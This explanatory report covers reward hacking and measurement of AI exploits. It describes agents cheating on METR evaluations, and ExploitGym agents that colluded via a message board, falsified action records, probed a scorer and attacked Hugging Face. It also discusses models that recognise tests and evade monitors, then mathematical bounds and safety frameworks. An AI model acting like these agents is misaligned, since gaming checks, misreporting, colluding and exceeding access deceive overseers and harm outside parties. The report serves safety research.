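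These rates are probably too low. METR looked for exploits in two ways, by reading runs with suspiciously high scores and by having another AI model review the runs. When it compared the methods on an older model, the first found three exploits and the second found four, with two in common. If the methods were independent, there would be about six exploits in total, one more than METR found. But both methods probably miss the same subtle cases, so the true number could be much higher.

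### An exploit that spoils the measurement

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating attempts.

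| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly but took an easier shortcut. Counting it as success gives credit for a skill that the task wasn't meant to measure. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

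METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The exploits had therefore forced METR to fall back partly on extrapolation. They also cause trouble for anyone who wants to plot exploit rates against capability, because cheating distorts the capability score as well. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions because of the review.)

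### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

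Agents began looking for other ways to pass when they got tasks they could not solve as intended, because the specified flaw could not yield the string. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three researchers, the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours by working out how the benchmark generates its strings.

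They could have submitted those strings and passed. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would also check the records of their actions to see how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent the following days trying to defeat it. They built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, tried to learn how the scorer worked and experimented with falsifying their records. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small, obvious tests.

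This work led the agents to attack Hugging Face in search of information about the scorer. METR had AI models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. For about 60 percent, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30 percent it was to find solutions or transcripts.

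OpenAI's own report on the incident instead describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The difference matters because an agent that steals an answer leaves the proxy unchanged, while one that studies the scorer may be preparing to manipulate it. METR's percentages are rough because the two motives were often hard to separate, the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully, and the model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack. But the evidence of adversarial behavior doesn't depend on these percentages, because the agents' experiments with falsified records and modified target programs are well documented.

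Two features of the incident are missing from the earlier measurements. First, the agents optimized against a scorer they imagined, so an experimenter who checked only the real scorer for weaknesses would have had no reason to expect the agents to falsify their records.

The agents also shared what they found. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of discovering some exploit. If they work alone, about 1.2 of them will use it on average. There is a 70 percent chance that at least one agent finds it, so if they share discoveries and all adopt the exploit, about 840 will use it on average. A test of isolated agents would therefore underestimate its use by a factor of 700. Not all of the real agents joined the attack, but more than 90 percent of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information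 for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do.

### New in kind, or familiar behavior with more access?

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account on Planned Obsolescence by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler. An agent trying very hard to complete its task may find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator.

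Past cases support the reader's view. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behavior by AI systems, many of them much simpler than current agents. Some systems broke constraints that their developers had thought unbreakable. Dharna and colleagues argue that modern AI models have not removed these old failures and can "supercharge" them. A collection of anecdotes can show that a behavior is old, but not how often it occurs or how fast it is growing.

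OpenAI describes the incident as part of the long history of reward hacking, and attributes it to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The company has an interest in presenting the incident as a rare case of a familiar problem, but it also published evidence of warning signs. Its researchers reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had increased as training went on, as had attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems in one of the runs. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms rose sharply.

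The conditions that drew agents to the message board were measurable too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A developer who had measured these relationships beforehand could have predicted that harder tasks and larger reasoning budgets would lead to more cheating.

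OpenAI found the trends in its training records only after the incident, once it knew what to look for. Extending those trends would have predicted more probing and more serious communication, but it is much less clear that it would have predicted hundreds of agents cooperating against another company. The familiar reading is right that the agents were gaming a test. Gao and colleagues had foreseen deliberate manipulation of the proxy in general terms, but not when it would happen or what form it would take. Similarly, speedrunners could guess that *Ocarina of Time* contained a memory exploit before they knew how to trigger it.

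The findings also suggest that forecasts based on the model alone are limited. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model compromises the systems around it during ExploitGym tasks. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public version of ChatGPT. With o3, the choice of tasks had made a 43-fold difference. Differences this large can hide a trend across successive models unless researchers keep the conditions the same.

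### Models that recognize a test

Watching for early signs of an exploit works only if a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, looked for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. Models' growing ability to recognize that they were being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, complicated the results. Evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in one experimental OpenAI training run.

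This can mislead a forecaster. Suppose an agent uses an exploit on 10 percent of ordinary tasks but on only 1 percent of those it recognizes as tests. If the share of tests it recognizes rises from 2 to 20.6 percent, the measured exploit rate falls from 9.8 to 8.1 percent. At 90 percent recognition, the measured rate is 1.9 percent, although the rate on ordinary tasks is still 10 percent. A trend line through these measurements would make the exploit appear to be disappearing.

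METR's tests could also overstate how much o3 would cheat in real work, if it treated some of the tasks as games. To check, METR told o3 that its task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. But METR concedes that the scenario was contrived enough that o3 could have recognized it wasn't real.

The same uncertainty affects attempts to train bad behavior away. OpenAI reports that teaching o3 to read and reason about rules against scheming cut its rate of covert actions in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, and the smaller o4-mini's from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent. It cautions that the models' awareness of being tested may have affected the results. For awareness to explain all of o3's improvement, the share of tests that o3 failed to recognize would have had to fall by 97 percent, even if o3 never acted covertly in tests it recognized.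 That seems unlikely, but awareness could explain part of the improvement.

METR regards some of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behavior as reassuring because the model cheated openly enough for people to catch it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to do this. METR thinks evaluators can't rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection by testing the finished model before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

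## How can measurements on weak optimizers be used for stronger ones?

A developer can use measurements of a weak optimizer to forecast what a stronger one will do, but the forecast is right only if some trend continues. In a few cases, the developer can instead prove a limit on what the stronger optimizer will do. These proofs don't depend on a trend continuing, but they cover only optimizers that select among the answers of a fixed model.

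### Limits that need no trend

Best-of-n sampling returns one of its n draws, so it can return an exploit only if at least one draw is an exploit. If the base policy gives exploits with probability $p$, the chance that n draws include one is at most $np$. Best-of-n can therefore make exploits, or any other class of answers, at most n times as likely. For example, if the base policy gives an exploit once in a million answers, best-of-1,000 returns one at most once in a thousand. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives a formula that implies the same limit. An answer that beats a fraction $Q$ of the base policy's answers becomes $nQ^{n-1}$ times as likely, which is at most n because $Q$ is never above 1.

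A developer rarely knows $p$ but can estimate an upper limit. If $m$ random answers contain no exploit, $p$ is below about $3/m$ with 95 percent confidence. To show that best-of-1,000 returns an exploit less than 1 percent of the time, the developer would need 300,000 answers without one. Running best-of-1,000 on 300 questions takes the same number of samples and leaves only 300 winners to check. But the bound holds for every proxy, including ones that nobody has trained yet, and unlike the Gumbel-tail forecasts, it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail.

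Jessica Taylor's quantilizer has a similar guarantee. It picks a random action from the top fraction $q$ of the base policy's actions, ranked by the proxy. Each action in that fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely, and the rest are never chosen. So if hidden harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, that means at most 10 times the harm when choosing from the top tenth and 100 times when choosing from the top hundredth.

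Suppose the base policy causes \$1 million in damage once in 10,000 tasks, or \$100 per task on average. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ then causes at most \$10,000 per task on average, and it reaches that maximum only if all the damaging actions rank in the top 1 percent. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action could cause \$1 million in damage on every task.

According to *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same cap on how much more likely it can make any action gets a higher expected proxy score than a quantilizer. If proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ averages 2.67, while best-of-100, which has the same cap, averages 2.51.

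#### Choosing how hard to optimize

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyze a practical version of a quantilizer for language models. It draws $N$ answers and returns a random one from the top $N/M$, which approximates a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$. They measure success by the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats a random answer from the base policy.

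Their analysis makes it possible to choose $M$ without fitting a curve. By the proxy's scores, the quantilizer wins a share $1 - 1/2M$ of comparisons. Let $\varepsilon$ be how often proxy and goal disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. The quantilizer makes any answer at most $M$ times as likely, so the disagreement about its answers is at most $M\varepsilon$, and its true win rate is at least

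$$1 - \frac{1}{2M} - M\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 percent, the guarantee is best near $M = 22$:

| M | Win rate by the proxy | Guaranteed true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| 22 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 89.5% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 49.9% |

Drawing more answers with $M$ fixed doesn't weaken the guarantee, whereas in plain best-of-N the guarantee weakens as $N$ grows. But the guarantee depends on a very accurate proxy. If proxy and goal disagree on 5 percent of ordinary comparisons, the best guaranteed win rate is 68 percent. Above 12.5 percent, the formula no longer guarantees that the quantilizer beats the base policy. The win rate also counts a disastrous answer as a single loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one.

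#### Where the guarantee is weak

Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions. An agent that chooses from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base policy, so the limit on its optimization is very weak. Quantilizing once over whole plans avoids this, but requires a base policy that produces whole plans.

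The bound also requires that hidden effects are never good. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of \$1,000 and half have a hidden cost of \$1,000. The average hidden cost is zero, but a quantilizer could choose only from the costly half. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base policy gives a guarantee.

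*Embedded Agency* objects on more practical grounds that it is unclear where a trustworthy base policy would come from or how to estimate its expected cost. It also warns that lowering $q$ may seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

### When the base policy changes

Both bounds multiply the base policy's rate of exploits or costs, so a bound computed for one model can't be carried over to a new model with a different rate. In the earlier five-step example, the weaker model completes the exploit once in 10 billion attempts, so best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in 10 million. The stronger model completes it once in 100,000 attempts, so best-of-1,000 can return it about 1 percent of the time, and the limit measured on the weaker model is too low for the stronger one by a factor of 100,000.

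The quantilizer's limit fails in the same way. If the exploit causes \$1 million in damage, the expected damage under the base policy rises from a hundredth of a cent to \$10 per attempt. With $q = 0.01$, the limit rises from one cent to \$1,000. The proofs still apply to the stronger model, but the developer has to measure that model first.

One way around this is to keep the new model close to the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses the fact that an agent can compute how much likelier each action is under a candidate policy than under a safe one. Data from the safe policy are therefore enough to set how far the candidate may depart from it. For example, if no action may become more than ten times as likely, an exploit that the old model used in one in a million tasks can appear in at most one in 100,000 with the new model. But this limit also rules out useful answers that only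 the new model would give.

The restriction is only as good as its reference policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines agents whose KL divergence from a model trained to imitate people must stay small. An imitator can't rule out everything people would never do, so it gives some of those actions a small probability, which reinforcement learning can increase. If the imitator gives such an action a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could take it once in 100 tasks.

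### Backtesting a forecast

Predicting a new model's behavior without measuring it requires a trend, and a backtest can show how well that trend has worked so far. The developer fits the trend to older or smaller models, writes down a prediction for a newer model before running it, and then scores the prediction. Writing the prediction down first prevents anyone from choosing a formula because it happens to fit the new result.

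The score means little without a simple forecast to compare it with, such as one of no change. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a trend line through the earlier models predicted an exploit rate of about 8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while assuming no change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have given 3.9 percent. If the new model then did 100 jobs without an exploit, that outcome would have had a probability of about 0.02 percent under the trend line and 1.9 percent under the no-change forecast. Both forecasts were poor, but the trend line was much worse.

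Researchers have already run parts of such a test. Gao and colleagues tested a forecast at a larger search budget, Deng and colleagues on a larger model in the same family, and Lyu and colleagues on new runs of the same model. Forecasting across model generations also requires accounting for changes in how developers train their models.

The main constraint is the number of generations available for backtesting. If one generation in ten brings a sudden new exploit, five successive backtests have a 59 percent chance of including none. A method that always predicts gradual change could pass all five and then miss a sudden exploit in the sixth.

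### Stand-ins for a stronger model

A developer could also imitate a stronger model by giving a weak one more attempts. Suppose the weak model solves 5 percent of tasks and the strong one is expected to solve half. If every task were equally hard, the weak model would also solve about half of them when given 14 attempts at each. The developer could then see which exploits turn up in those attempts.

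Equal success on honest tasks doesn't imply equal success at exploits. In the five-step example, the weaker model's chance of completing the exploit in 14 attempts is still about 7,000 times lower than the stronger model's chance in one. Andy Jones measured how search trades off against training in Hex, and Krajewski and colleagues did the same for programming problems, but neither study measured exploits. A direct test would check whether the smaller of two existing models, given many attempts, finds the exploits that the larger one finds in a few.

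For a better-controlled test, a developer could plant exploits that take 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps and estimate the length that each model completes half the time. If a model's chance of success at each step is $p$, that length is $\log 0.5/\log p$, or about 3 steps for $p$ = 80 percent, 7 for 90 percent and 14 for 95 percent. The developer could extrapolate this length because it grows steadily across these models. In a small test of the 20-step exploit alone, the 80 percent model could easily have no successes.

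*Hack-Verifiable Environments* already has much of what this would require. Its simulated file system includes a tool for decrypting files, so a designer could put the solution behind one encrypted file or ten. The researchers set five difficulty levels for the games, for example by adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and ran an experiment on how difficult the exploits were.

Such a scale would measure ability only if the models tried to use the exploits. A developer could tell each model to use them in one set of runs and say nothing about them in another. The first set would show what the model can do, and the second what it is inclined to do.

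### Detecting a bad policy instead of predicting it

Pan and colleagues suggest using weak optimizers for detection rather than forecasting. A detector compares an unfamiliar policy with a trusted one, a small network that people have checked, and decides whether the unfamiliar policy behaves badly. Their task, POLYNOMALY, contains 74 policies for the highway and COVID simulators, produced by training networks of different sizes. One of the researchers labeled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its performance on the goal, and the team left out ambiguous cases.

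Their baseline detectors run the unfamiliar policy in the simulator and, at regular intervals, compute how likely each policy would be to take each action in that situation. They measure the difference between these probability distributions using either the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger distance. The anomaly score is either the average or the range of the distances over the run.

The table shows how often each detector gives a random problematic policy a higher score than a random acceptable one. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

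| Flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging: speed counts only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging: speed replaces commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
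| COVID: political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scores below 60 percent on at least one task, and none is best on all tasks. On the proxy that led large networks to block the ramp, the two averages do little better than guessing. The samples are also small. The 81 percent in the first row is 17 of 21 pairs ranked correctly.

Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. All three detectors reach 0.824 on the first task, but a detector that flagged every policy would get the same score, because seven of the ten policies are problematic.

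More fundamentally, these detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, not how harmful it is. A much more capable agent will differ from a small trusted network even when it behaves well, so false alarms should become more common as the capability gap grows. Using the detector during training would also optimize the policy against it, as Pan and colleagues point out.

### Leaving a margin for the next model

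Safety frameworks, which set out how AI companies will handle dangerous abilities, have to account for the time between evaluations. Suppose a company tests its models after every fourfold increase in training compute. If the test's threshold is set at the dangerous level, a model can pass one evaluation and become dangerous well before the next. With a threshold at one sixth of the compute needed to reach the dangerous level, a model that narrowly passes will have at most two thirds of the needed compute at the next evaluation.

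This margin also depends on a trend, because the company has to predict what a model will be able to do with six times as much compute. Multi-step exploits make that prediction harder. If four times the compute doubles the success rate at each step, a five-step exploit becomes 32 times as likely to succeed, and could go from 1 to 32 percent between two evaluations. Marklund and colleagues prove that some limit on capability can avert catastrophe while leaving the system useful, but their theorem doesn't specify the limit.

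Anthropic's original 2023 policy backed its margin with a promise to stop developing and deploying models if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with a heavily revised one, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it dropped the pledge. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and for Risk Reports with external review. These reports can show how much margin is left, but it protects people only if the company acts when the margin runs out.

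Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to when a company should test its models. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which explains the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A testing schedule based on training compute would miss some of these improvements. OpenAI responded with a growing set of automated evaluations that could keep pace, along with slower studies by experts.

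Those rules already required safeguards during development for models at the highest risk level, which OpenAI calls Critical. The Hugging Face attack then showed that testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the attack, and early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run.

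The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The company now requires monitoring of every token in its most capable training runs, which adds about 20 percent to the computation. A margin that ends at release would not have helped, because the model that did most of the damage had never been released.
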